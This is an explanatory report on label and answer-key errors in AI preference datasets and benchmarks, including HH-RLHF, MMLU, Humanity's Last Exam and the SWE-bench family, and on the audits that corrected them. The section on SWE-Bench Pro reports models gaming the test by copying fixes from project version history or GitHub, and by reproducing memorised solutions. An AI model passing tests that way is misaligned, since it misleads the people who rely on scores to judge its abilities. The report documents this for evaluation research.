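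Labelling errors may also spread into the models. On the flagged preference items, reward models typically agreed with the label 38% of the time, but Skywork-Reward V2, which ranks high on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, agreed with 78%. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs from public preference datasets, the same pool that benchmark builders draw on. The training data may have included benchmark items, the developers may have tuned the model to the benchmarks in other ways, or the model may have learned the same labelling habits independently. Skywork published the training data for an earlier generation of its reward models but not for this one, so Land and Bikel could not check for overlap and treat the 78% only as a reason to investigate.

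### Mistakes or honest disagreement

It is hard to say how many preference labels are wrong, because people can disagree without anyone making a mistake. If three-quarters of people preferred the same response in every pair and nobody mislabelled anything, a perfect reward model would score the majority's choice higher and so contradict 25% of the labels. Two people labelling the same pair would agree 62.5% of the time. Both figures match HH-RLHF, where reward models contradict about 25% of labels and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers about 63% of the time.

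The numbers would be exactly the same if every pair instead had a single right answer and each person missed it a quarter of the time. So neither the reward models' rejections nor the overall agreement rate can distinguish mistakes from disagreement.

A model that Song's team trained on HH-RLHF gave the chosen response the higher score on 71% of ordinary training pairs but only 41% of the pairs that Gemini had faulted, although it had trained on both. This shows that the faulted labels conflict with the rest of the dataset, but not that they are wrong, since a sincere minority opinion would conflict with it too.

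Song's team also audited HelpSteer2, in which people rate single responses from 0 to 4. One response received a 4 although every date it listed as a Thursday in 2024 was wrong, while another with the same fault received a low score. A difference in taste can't explain the two scores, because the dates can be checked. Gemini classified 18 of 70 suspicious pairs of ratings as contradictions, compared with 4 of 70 pairs in a control group.

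For everything else, the most useful evidence would come from people. If the same person changes their answer when they see the pair again a month later, the first label was probably careless or the choice a toss-up. If they repeat it and can give a reason, it is a preference. Several labels per pair would show whether labellers split evenly or only one disagreed, and information about the labellers would show whether their answers vary with age, religion or politics. Labellers could also see the strongest objection to their choice, such as the danger of test-driving while drunk, and decide whether to keep it. HH-RLHF gives only the chosen and the rejected response for each pair, so nobody can run these checks with the published data. None of the error estimates for HH-RLHF uses new human labels.

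On current evidence, plain mistakes probably affect roughly 10% to 20% of HH-RLHF's labels. The upper end comes from Gemini's rates on random pairs. The lower end allows for a stricter standard of proof, since the most cautious of the three judges found about a third fewer contradictions than Gemini. Much of the rest of the disputed 25% is likely to be close calls, where flipping the label would be no more correct than leaving it.

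### Corrections outside the original release

The version of HH-RLHF that Song and colleagues examined in 2026, four years after the dataset's release, still had the label in favour of test-driving after a few drinks. Repairs exist only in separate releases. Wang, Zheng and their colleagues published a copy with a preference-strength score for every pair, and a validation set cleaned by GPT-4. Developers can use the scores to drop doubtful pairs or give them less weight without having to decide who was right. Land and Bikel published their flagged items as a separate dataset, which helps only those who know to look for it.

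## Wrong answers in examinations for language models, 2024–2026

An exam question is easier to audit than a preference pair because it should have one right answer, which an auditor can check against a textbook or with an expert. For years the standard exam for language models was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Students collected its questions from free online sources.

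### The faults in MMLU

In the most thorough audit of MMLU, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2025), 14 experts checked 5,700 questions, 100 drawn at random from each subject. The experts first decided whether the question and its options were clear, then how many options were correct, and finally whether the answer key marked the correct option. Where possible, they also found the question's original source. The checked questions, with any faults noted, form the MMLU-Redux dataset.

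| Type of fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | An econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which is missing |
| Unclear options | Part of a chemistry question has become option A, and option D is gone |
| No correct answer | The builders cut five options to four and lost the right one |
| Several correct answers | Two options in a logic question are equivalent, but only one counts |
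| Wrong key | A simple virology question about pandemics has the wrong option marked |

More than 9% of the checked questions had a fault, and the team estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions do. The figures presumably differ because the sample weighted every subject equally, although some subjects have many more questions than others.

The faults are spread very unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and 33 of those had a wrong answer key. One key listed sending European and American army teams to West Africa as the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks. Most virology questions came from a textbook's quizzes, and the builders probably garbled the answers while copying them. More than 20% of the questions in college chemistry and logical fallacies had faults, as did more than 10% in eight other subjects. Three annotators agreed perfectly on which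 formal logic questions were faulty but noticeably less well on the virology questions, so a stricter or more lenient team might have reported a different percentage for virology.

Gema and colleagues also report that the faults change model rankings. For five of the worst-affected subjects, they compared scores on all the checked questions with scores on only the sound ones. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first. But only 43 virology questions were sound, so a single answer changed a model's score by more than two percentage points.

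The paper's second example must contain a mistake. It reports that GPT-4 scored 91% on the human sexuality questions and 43% once the faulty ones were removed. A model that gets 91 of 100 questions right has only nine wrong answers, so it can score 43% only if no more than about 16 questions remain. That would mean a far larger share of faulty questions than in virology, the subject with the most faults. The comparison covers only some of the worst subjects, so it is not evidence that the overall MMLU ranking was wrong.

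### How wrong keys limit a score

Suppose that a share ρ of an exam's questions have a wrong key. A model that knows every answer will disagree with all those keys, so it scores 1 − ρ. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model gets 90%. For any other model, let a be the share of sound questions it answers correctly and m the share of wrong keys it happens to match:

score = (1 − ρ)a + ρm

A model that gives the same wrong answer as the key has usually learned a common misconception or seen the exam during training. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. A model that answers 95% of the correctly keyed questions correctly and has memorised half of the wrong keys scores higher, at 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 90.5%.

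In MMLU's professional law and formal logic subjects, some models matched the answer key on faulty questions at least as often as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the questions. But questions with vague wording or two right answers also count as faulty, and a model can match the key on those without having memorised it. For the same reason, a perfect model could score somewhat higher on MMLU than the 93.5% implied by the estimate that 6.49% of its questions are faulty.

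Wrong answer keys also make good models look more alike. Suppose 5% of a test's keys are wrong and neither of two models matches them. If one model gets 1% of the remaining questions wrong and the other gets 5% wrong, they score about 94% and 90%. The second model makes five times as many real mistakes, but its measured error rate is less than twice as high.

### Real mistakes among the faulty questions

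Developers tend to retire an exam when scores level off at 90% or 95%, assuming that the remaining mistakes are mostly due to errors in the exam itself. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested that assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). They gave several leading models questions from 15 older benchmarks and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the answer key where it was mistaken and removed badly written questions. They call the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect model should score 100%.

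The team removed 26 of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and corrected the listed answer to another. These changes affected 9% of the questions, although the figure in the paper's introduction is 5%. One removed problem begins with ten cattle stalls but later mentions twenty. Later auditors also screened GSM8K with statistics. In MMLU's high school mathematics section, the team removed only two of 270 questions.

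The worst results came from tests of reading and understanding pictures. The team removed 16% to 34% of the questions in three reading tests, mostly because the questions allowed more answers than anyone could list. One of these tests includes deliberately unanswerable questions, which crowd workers made by altering ordinary ones. One worker replaced "is" with "isn't", which produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" In a test about photographs, the team removed 352 of 600 questions, including one that asked whether a baby had socks on when the picture didn't show its feet.

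On most of the 15 benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent errors were due to faults in the benchmark. The rest were real errors, and on most of the cleaned benchmarks no model scored 100%. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets doing so because "it" got full of ink. Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, said that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time.

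These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may not make the same mistakes. The method also can't find a faulty question if every model's answer matches the key, which is likely when the models have learned the same misconception or memorised the exam. Vendrow and colleagues therefore treat their counts of faulty questions as minimums.

### How Humanity's Last Exam let in wrong keys

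When models score highly on an exam, the usual response is to write a harder one. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) in January 2025. They kept only questions that leading models had failed to answer, which made the exam difficult but also raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys.

Suppose that people submit 100 questions, five of which have a wrong key, and that the models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter rejects 76 of the 95 sound questions and keeps 19. It keeps all five faulty ones, assuming that the models never give the same wrong answer as the key. Five of the remaining 24 questions, or 21%, now have a wrong key. If w is the share of wrong keys among submissions and s the share of sound questions that models can solve, the share after filtering is:

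w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − s))

The effect grows as models improve. If models could solve 95% of the sound questions, fewer than five sound questions would remain, and about half of all the remaining questions would have a wrong answer key.

HLE's actual filter was about as strict as the one in the example, since about 19% of contributors' attempts passed it. Nobody knows how many attempts had wrong answer keys, and many may have been new versions of the same question. But a contributor who keeps changing a question until the models fail can easily end up with a version whose key is wrong. Contributors also had good reasons to keep trying. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors describe prizes of $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and the organizers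 offered co-authorship to everyone whose question they accepted.

Human reviewers could have removed the wrong answer keys, and they rejected most of the questions that had passed the filter. But according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, they did not have to verify a question's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. Many of the questions need graduate-level knowledge of a narrow subject, and checking one properly can take far longer.

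The maintainers also offered a bounty for reporting errors after the release. An early version of *Humanity's Last Exam* reports 3,000 questions and later versions report 2,500, so the maintainers had removed some before outsiders published their audits.

### The chemistry and biology answers

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in July 2025. It had tried its own agent on the exam's chemistry and biology questions and found some official answers puzzling. According to *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), the audit covered the 321 questions in these subjects without images. An agent called Crow searched the scientific literature for evidence about each official answer and its explanation, and independent experts also assessed answers.

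FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. The literature supported about half, and about 20% depended on interpretation.

One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a handful of atoms. Chemists predict that it is a solid, and some doubt that it would behave like a noble gas. FutureHouse cited a paper on the Earth's noble gases that omits oganesson. Another question asks how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampoule after opening it in sterile conditions. The key gives one hour, but FutureHouse reads the US standard as applying that limit to vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately.

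A question about snakeflies, a group of insects, is less clear. According to the answer key, people have recorded adults feeding on nectar. FutureHouse could not find such a record, but one may still exist. The margin of error does not account for judgements of this kind.

FutureHouse had an interest in the result. Rodriques (2024), in *PaperQA2*, had announced the agent behind Crow as the first with "superhuman performance" at searching scientific literature, and such an agent looks better if the exam is wrong where the two disagree. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that its tools and experts had approved. This set probably favours agents that search the literature in the same way. But FutureHouse published examples with its reasoning, so readers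 can check at least those.

The maintainers responded with their own review and added the results to *Humanity's Last Exam* by September 2025. They had experts recheck a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule the maintainers consider closer to FutureHouse's method. The lower end of FutureHouse's range is also about 25%, so much of the apparent dispute comes from how many experts have to object.

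The maintainers report a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam. They argue that such rates are normal for expert-level questions, since doctors, for example, often disagree about complex cases. That is true, but a question on which good doctors disagree is a poor exam question. Even if the answer key is defensible, a model gets no credit for giving the answer that other good doctors prefer.

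The maintainers also announced a version called HLE-Rolling, which they intend to keep updating. The main exam still had 2,500 questions when *Nature* published the paper in January 2026. The paper's abstract still describes each question as having a solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

### Alibaba's repair of the whole exam

In February 2026 a team at the Chinese company Alibaba released a corrected version of all 2,500 questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of work. In the first round, outside experts examined each question, answer and explanation, several models attempted the question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts decided whether to accept it. They accepted 668 questions without changes.

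In the second round, two expert teams independently proposed repairs to the questions that looked fixable, and models suggested more. Alibaba's experts then chose or combined proposals, trying to preserve what each question was meant to test. They revised 1,143 questions this way. One answer key had given the wrong brain location for the damage that paralysed a patient's eye muscles. A chemistry problem had no solution until the experts corrected the molecular masses.

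The remaining 689 questions stayed in the dataset with the label "uncertain". Alibaba's experts could not verify these because they lacked the specialist knowledge, disagreed with each other or needed an assumption that the question didn't state. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Many questions in engineering and the humanities are therefore labelled "uncertain" because nobody could check them reliably, and they may be sound.

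The team tested several models on the questions without pictures, before and after the changes. "Repaired questions" in the table are those whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
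| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues put the overall gain at 7 to 10 points, and the average in the table is 9. The corrections separated two models that had tied but otherwise left the ranking unchanged. Some gaps shrank, and DeepSeek's distance behind Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 5.1 points to 2.4. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained slightly less than average, so there is no sign that the repairs favoured it.

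The repaired questions were easier than the others, at least for the weaker models. Grok got 43% of them right after the repair, but only about 24% of the unrepaired ones. The selection effect could explain this. A question with a wrong key gets through the filter however easy it is, so many models can answer it once someone corrects the key. But the repairs may also have favoured the models. Alibaba's experts could see the models' answers when choosing a new key, and wherever they adopted a wrong one, scores would rise undeservedly. The published scores don't show how much each explanation contributed.

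### Comparing the estimates for Humanity's Last Exam

The various percentages for HLE measure different things, so they can't all be estimates of the share of wrong keys.

| Source | Questions covered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Answers that published research contradicts | 29% |
| HLE's maintainers | A biology, chemistry and health subset | Questions on which experts disagreed | 18%, or 25% if one dissent is enough |
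| HLE's maintainers | The exam overall | Questions on which experts disagreed | 15.4% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Questions revised in any part | 46% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Questions left uncertain | 28% |

Alibaba's 46% is the easiest figure to misread because it includes questions with a correct answer but a faulty explanation. Those questions don't affect scores, since graders look only at the answer. Some of the other revisions fixed symbols or formatting. Adding the uncertain questions gives 73%, but that is only the share of questions that Alibaba's experts did not accept as they stood.

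Judging by the scores, the team repaired the wording or answer of roughly a quarter of the questions without pictures, or about 560, though the paper does not highlight the number. A model's gain on the whole exam should equal its gain on the repaired questions times their share of the exam. Gemini gained 7.8 points overall and 29.9 on the repaired questions, which implies a share of 26%. The same calculation for the other models gives between 24% and 29%.

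Probably 15% to 25% of HLE's questions could cause a good answer to be marked wrong. The lower figure is the maintainers' own rate for the whole exam. The upper figure is close to the share Alibaba repaired, which includes some minor fixes but leaves out any faults among the uncertain questions. A perfect model would score about 75% to 85% on the original exam. This mattered little at release, when the best models scored below 10%, but as scores approach that range, a model may stop improving on the exam because it already answers the sound questions correctly.

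### Repairs that add new faults

MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, meant to fix the older test. Its builders used a language model to write additional wrong options, which made guessing harder and lowered scores. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the new options were too implausible to fool anyone and that others were also correct. A second correct option lowers scores too, because some models will choose it and lose the point, so lower scores are poor evidence that a test has improved.

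BenchMarker is a tool that uses AI models to check multiple-choice questions for three kinds of flaw that teachers try to avoid. It searches the web for each question, since a model may have seen it there. It also looks for questions that a model can answer from the options alone. For example, if three options are types of waste and the fourth is a drink, a model might pick the drink as the odd one out. To separate such guesses from reasoning, the tool has models reconstruct the missing question from the options. It reports a shortcut only if they pick the right option but reconstruct the wrong question. Finally, it checks each question against 19 rules for writing exams, such as having exactly one right answer.

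Balepur and colleagues applied the tool to 12 benchmarks. It found 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, on the web. In HellaSwag, where models choose the most likely continuation of a short text, every question broke at least two of the writing rules. The format probably explains much of that result, since a text without an ending is bound to break rules written for school exams. Models scored higher on questions that were online and lower on those with several writing errors. Removing the questions with writing errors changed the ranking of models more than removing questions at random did.

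The tool's verdicts are only moderately reliable. On the writing rules, its best judges matched human reviewers in about 81% of cases, but a program that never reported an error would have matched them in 74%. On exams written for students, where errors are rarer, OpenAI's GPT-5 matched people's verdicts 87% of the time, compared with 93% for such a program. The web search was better at avoiding false alarms, with 86% precision, but it missed many questions that people could find online.

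### Which versions developers use

The corrected exams are mostly separate datasets that developers can choose to use. Gema and colleagues did not replace MMLU's official answer key, and in their first analysis they only marked the faulty questions. Vendrow and colleagues note that some developers stopped reporting GSM8K scores once models reached about 95%. Dropping the test avoids the errors in its answer key, but it also leaves the simple mistakes that models still make on it uncounted.

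The original HLE was still the usual version when Alibaba published its corrections in February 2026, and Zhai and colleagues write that developers cite scores on it as evidence of their models' reasoning. A developer who switches to the corrected version can expect to score about nine points higher. Readers who compare that score with a rival's score on the original will mistake the effect of the corrections for progress, unless the developer names the version or reports both scores.

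## Faulty tests in coding benchmarks, 2024–2026

Coding benchmarks run a model's code against tests instead of comparing its answers with a key. These tests can reject correct code or accept code that doesn't work. Auditors have found both faults in SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, and in the two sets that developers adopted in its place, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

### How SWE-bench scores a fix

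*SWE-bench* started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes that other programmers review before accepting) from 12 popular Python projects. It kept accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. Of these, it kept only those where at least one of the new tests failed without the rest of the change and passed with it. This left 2,294 tasks.

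A model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix (438,000 lines on average), but not the tests. It submits a patch, or set of edits to the code. The grading program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests check that the patch resolves the issue, and pass-to-pass tests check that it hasn't broken anything that worked before. The model gets credit only if every test passes. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

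### Four ways the tests fail

Some tests are too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user complains that pyreverse, pylint's tool for drawing diagrams of a program, ignores type hints, which are notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this added a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file begins by importing that function by name, although the user's complaint never mentions the name.

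Suppose a model solves the problem but calls its function `read_hint`, or adds a few lines to an existing function instead. The test file tries to import `get_annotation`, which doesn't exist in the model's code, so Python stops with an import error before running any of the tests. The model gets no credit, even though its diagrams would show the type hints as the user wanted.

Other tests check features that the task description leaves out. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three issues with one function. The description mentions only one, but the tests cover all three.

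Tests can also be too weak. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a charting library. The task is to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in either of its inputs, x and y. The test only uses data with missing values in both. One AI system's patch passed, although it crashed when only x had missing values.

A description can also be misleading. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a SWE-Bench Pro task whose instructions show a line of text beginning with one space, while the hidden test expects two. A model would fail by following the instructions exactly. Weak tests raise scores and the other three faults lower them, so a benchmark with all four can overrate one model and underrate another.

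### The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI uses coding benchmarks to help judge whether its models can act autonomously in ways that might be dangerous. It noticed that some SWE-bench tasks were nearly impossible, so in 2024 it had 93 software developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three developers separately rated each task on whether the description was clear enough and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. If any of the three saw a serious problem, OpenAI dropped the task.

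The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks for these or other problems. One developer's objection was enough to remove a task, so 68.3% isn't a good estimate of how many were broken. If three developers each wrongly and independently objected to 10% of sound tasks, they would together remove about 27% of the sound ones. OpenAI accepted this loss to be more confident in the tasks it kept.

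About 540 tasks remained, and OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on the new set. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that removing impossible tasks contributed to the increase.

The developers had mostly looked for tests that reject good code. They could mention weak tests, which accept bad code, in a comment box but had no separate rating for them. Later outside papers found that many weak tests remained.

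### Leaked solutions and wrong patches that passed

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) at York University examined 251 patches that GPT-4 wrote for the original SWE-bench and that passed all the tests. Three of the researchers compared each patch with the programmers' fix. For 82 patches (33%), the issue or the comments below it already contained the solution. Another 78 (31%) were wrong, incomplete or in the wrong part of the code, but passed because the tests were weak.

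The researchers cut GPT-4's score from 12.47% to 3.97%, which is probably too low. They excluded every patch with a leaked solution, although such a patch may be correct and the model may not have needed the hint. Models normally see only the issue, so a solution in a later comment would not have helped them. The 12.47% also includes 35 patches that the researchers did not examine because the logs did not show that those patches had passed every test.

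SWE-bench Verified was no better. The same system had solved 112 of its tasks, but 37 of those had leaked solutions, and the system's patches for another 25 were incorrect or incomplete.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found that one reason incorrect patches pass is that the grading program runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break something that another file tests. When they ran all of each project's tests on patches from three leading AI systems, they found failures in 7.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified.

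The researchers then had a language model write new tests to find cases where a patch and the original fix behaved differently. These tests found differences in 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't always an error, because an issue can allow several behaviours. The researchers checked 77 of these patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong. From this they estimate that 11% of all passing patches were incorrect and that the systems' scores were about six percentage points too high.

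Yu and colleagues used a similar method on every system that had published its patches. They found that 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had weak tests and that the grading program often parsed test results incorrectly, for example by treating a comment in the log as the name of a test. After they fixed both problems, 169 patches that had passed now failed. About a quarter of the leaderboard's entries changed rank, and the top two systems tied. The 26 tasks are a minimum, because this method detects a weak test only if some system has submitted a wrong patch that passes it.

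### OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that were too strict, 18.8% had tests that checked unstated features, and 5.1% had other problems.

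OpenAI had chosen tasks that were hard for a strong model, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole set. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the 500 tasks in the set.

The audit gives little information about the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved them consistently, their tests must accept at least one solution, but they may still reject other correct ones. The tests may also be too weak, which a model's success would hide. So 16% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate for the whole set. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, mentions an earlier estimate of 5–10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

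If the 82 tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests require an option called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. While working on the task, the model recalled that the option had appeared in a particular version of the software, which suggested it had learned about the fix during training.

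OpenAI then tested for contamination more broadly. It used GPT-5 to question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, adapting its prompts, while another model rated how much their answers revealed. A further check excluded cases in which GPT-5's own prompts had revealed too much. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. This shows that contamination existed, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks it affected for each model or how much it raised their scores.

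On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### From recommendation to retraction

Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind Humanity's Last Exam, released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and 731 of the tasks are public, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public*. The public tasks come from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. Scale AI hoped these licences would discourage companies from training on the tasks.

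Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that its builders kept vaguely described issues, which earlier benchmarks tended to drop, and had people add a clear problem statement and a list of requirements. The tasks were larger, with an average fix of 107 lines across four files. Scale Labs reported first scores of 23.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1, while most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the center's adoption of the benchmark for its public dashboard.

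The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urged developers not to follow it. The post described an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude, that found many weak tests. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but the tests always supply one. In another, a bug in the original code made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The tests came from that faulty version, so a model that wrote the operator correctly would fail. Another person commented that they had audited the whole set, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable and reported this to the maintainers, but got no reply.

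OpenAI published its own audit on 8 July. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the code and investigated the failures, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers were more likely to find several faults in the same task, and they reported weak tests more than twice as often.

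OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% and retracted its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged, so any faults there would raise the figure.

### How a model can score 80% when a third of the tasks are broken

The best reported score on the public set was then 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro* attributes it to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones.

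A model can still pass a broken task. Incomplete code can pass a weak test. When the instructions are vague, a model may happen to choose the interpretation the tests require, or guess a function's name from the style of the surrounding code. It may also remember the original fix from training.

Models could also look up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June because some models copied the fix from the project's version history. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model had copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Without access to GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

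The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months also exaggerates the models' progress, because the two scores come from different setups. Scale AI measured the lower score with the same simple software for every model, while developers usually report scores from software they have tuned for their own models. CAIS found that GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with CAIS's plain setup and 54.7% with OpenAI's. OpenAI had reported 57.7%.

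### Scale AI's corrected version

Scale AI had removed some faulty tests in February 2026, including some that worked only in 2025. Its main response was SWE-Bench Pro V2, which it produced with Reflection AI and released on 22 September, according to Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*. Dan and colleagues cite OpenAI's 30% estimate without disputing it, and write that as models improve, a growing share of their remaining failures comes from flaws in the tasks.

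The team used AI agents to look for faults, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking what the agents flagged in the last round. The team then reviewed the whole set again before release. Altogether it repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grading program or environment faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
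| Tests too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The total of 480 is 66% of the original set, but it probably includes tasks that weren't broken. Most repairs to the grading program were technical, such as running only the relevant tests instead of a project's entire collection, and many of the tasks repaired this way may have been graded correctly before. Excluding the grading faults and the "other" row leaves 212 tasks, or 29% of the original set. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two teams sorted faults differently and may not have flagged the same tasks.

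With one small exception, the engineers did not change the tests. If the tests required something reasonable that the instructions left out, the engineers added it to the instructions, and if the tests were wrong, they discarded the task. After engineers rewrote the instructions for a flagged task, another engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve the task from the new instructions alone.

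In one task, a program has to list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test checks for the name "Sample", but the old instructions led models to answer "Sample.app", so every model failed. Once the instructions said to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems the team tried solved it.

On V2, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra 96.9% and the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 87.2%. The repairs can't be credited with the whole increase over earlier scores, because these models are also newer. The near-perfect scores show that almost none of the remaining tasks are impossible. But the tests may still accept wrong code, and models may have memorized fixes during training, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge.

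V2 may also slightly favour the models that helped to audit it. The team found some faults by looking at tasks that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had failed. This method finds tasks unfair to those two models but can miss tasks unfair only to others. The effect is probably small, because only 39 of the 200 tasks flagged in the last round were found through this step alone.

### The same faults in training tasks

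Developers also train models on tasks like these, rewarding code that passes the tests. If the tests reject correct code, the model learns to avoid writing it. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a public training dataset built much like SWE-bench. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote alternative fixes and ran them. The audit counted a task's tests as too strict only if they rejected a fix that at least one model still rated as reasonable after review.

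The audit found 1,091 such tasks, or 48%, and both models agreed on 963 of them. No person judged whether the alternative fixes were reasonable, so the exact figure is uncertain. But the audit covered nearly the whole dataset, not just the tasks that a model had failed. Its result is also not far from the 61.1% of original SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had flagged for unfair tests. Only 184 of 588 repair attempts produced a task that passed the audit without giving away the solution.

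### What developers and researchers report now

OpenAI did not name a replacement for SWE-Bench Pro, but called for new benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing models. The company Datacurve already had one, DeepSWE, with 113 original tasks. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's hand-written tests check what the code does, not how the programmer wrote it. Artificial Analysis had switched to DeepSWE in June.

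Other developers still use SWE-Bench Pro. In late October, Morph, a coding-tools company, listed a developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. The leaderboards Morph follows had no SWE-Bench Pro scores for several other recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The highest score in Scale AI's standardised tests of the public set was 61.5%, so a score means little unless the developer names the version and the setup.

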